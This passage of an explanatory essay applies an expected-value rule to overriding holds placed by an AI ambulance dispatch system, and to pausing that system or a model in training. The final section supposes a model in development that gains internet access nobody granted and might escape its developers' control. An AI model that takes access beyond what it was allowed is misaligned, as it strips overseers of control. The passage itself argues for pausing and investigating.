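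Whether to believe that a hold was unjustified depends on the evidence, but whether to stop it also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the hold is unjustified. Let H be the harm that stopping it avoids if it is unjustified, and B the benefit that stopping it loses if it is justified. On average, stopping does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Equivalently, p must be greater than B/(B + H). If H and B are equal, the dispatcher should stop the hold when it is more likely than not to be unjustified. If H is four times B, a probability just above 20 per cent is enough. People can therefore have good reason to stop a hold that they believe is probably justified.

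Suppose that sending the ambulance raises the caller's chance of survival by 50 percentage points, so H is half a life. If a fire is coming, sending it loses one life on balance, so B is 1. The dispatcher should then send the ambulance only if the hold is more than two-thirds likely to be unjustified. In the earlier example, the odds were 2 to 1 that a harmful-looking hold was justified, so p is one third and the dispatcher should leave the hold in place. If a quick check that would catch nine good reasons in ten finds nothing, p rises to 83 per cent and the ambulance should go. Finding nothing with a check that would catch only one in ten raises p to just 36 per cent, so the ambulance should stay.

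The answer changes if a second ambulance is idle at the same station. Sending the first would then do almost no harm even if there were a fire, so a slight suspicion would justify it. The dispatcher may also be able to send the crew towards the caller while asking the system what it expects. If an alarm sounds a minute later, the crew can turn round, having lost about two minutes.

Someone who refuses to give p a single value can still use the rule if every value they consider possible is on the same side of the threshold. B and H could both be enormous for all anyone knows. This does not favour leaving the hold alone unless there is some reason, such as a good record on earlier puzzling holds, to expect hidden benefits to outweigh hidden harms. The rule also treats all lives alike, so a city that thinks it owes more to a patient who has already called would have to give that patient's death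 extra weight.

The same reasoning applies to switching off the whole system. Suppose the supplier retrained it last month, and the city thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the system now has the wrong aim. The system saves 30 more people a year than human dispatchers would if its aim is good, and 60 fewer if it is not. A two-week inquiry would establish whether the aim is good. The table compares four policies over a year.

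| Policy | Expected lives saved, compared with human dispatchers |
|---|---|
| Switch the system off for the year | 0 |
| Run it all year without an inquiry | 7.5 |
| Pause it for the inquiry, then act on the result | 21.6 |
| Run it during the inquiry, then act on the result | 21.9 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the inquiry, because the city learns whether to keep the system before most of the year has passed. The pause itself reduces the expected gain by about 0.3 lives, since the system is still more likely to help than to harm during those two weeks. An inquiry is worthless only if no result would change what the city does. Even one that detected a wrong aim only 60 per cent of the time, and never raised a false alarm, would be worth holding, with an expected gain of about 16 lives if the city also paused the system.

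Pausing is the better choice if the chance that the system has a wrong aim exceeds one third. It is also better at lower probabilities if engineers cannot examine the system properly while it runs, or if a faulty system could do irreversible damage in two weeks. The city can reverse a pause, unlike a death caused by keeping the system running.

### Pausing a model in development

AI developers face the same decision when a model does something unexpected. Suppose a company discovers that a model it is still training has gained limited access to the internet, and nobody knows why. The company could stop all work on the model while it investigates.

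The company could decide whether to pause without establishing what the model had been trying to do or whether it had a good reason. Pausing might delay the company's work by two weeks, but a model that escaped its control might do lasting damage. If that damage were 500 times as bad as the delay, the rule would favour pausing whenever the probability of such an escape was above about 0.2 per cent. In one respect, the case for pausing is stronger here than it was for the dispatch system, because the delay would probably harm few people outside the company, whereas patients may die when a good dispatch system is off.

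The easier it is to stop and restart a system, the less evidence people need before stopping it. A city that wants to be able to stop its AI dispatch system on little evidence has to keep enough trained dispatchers to take over at short notice.
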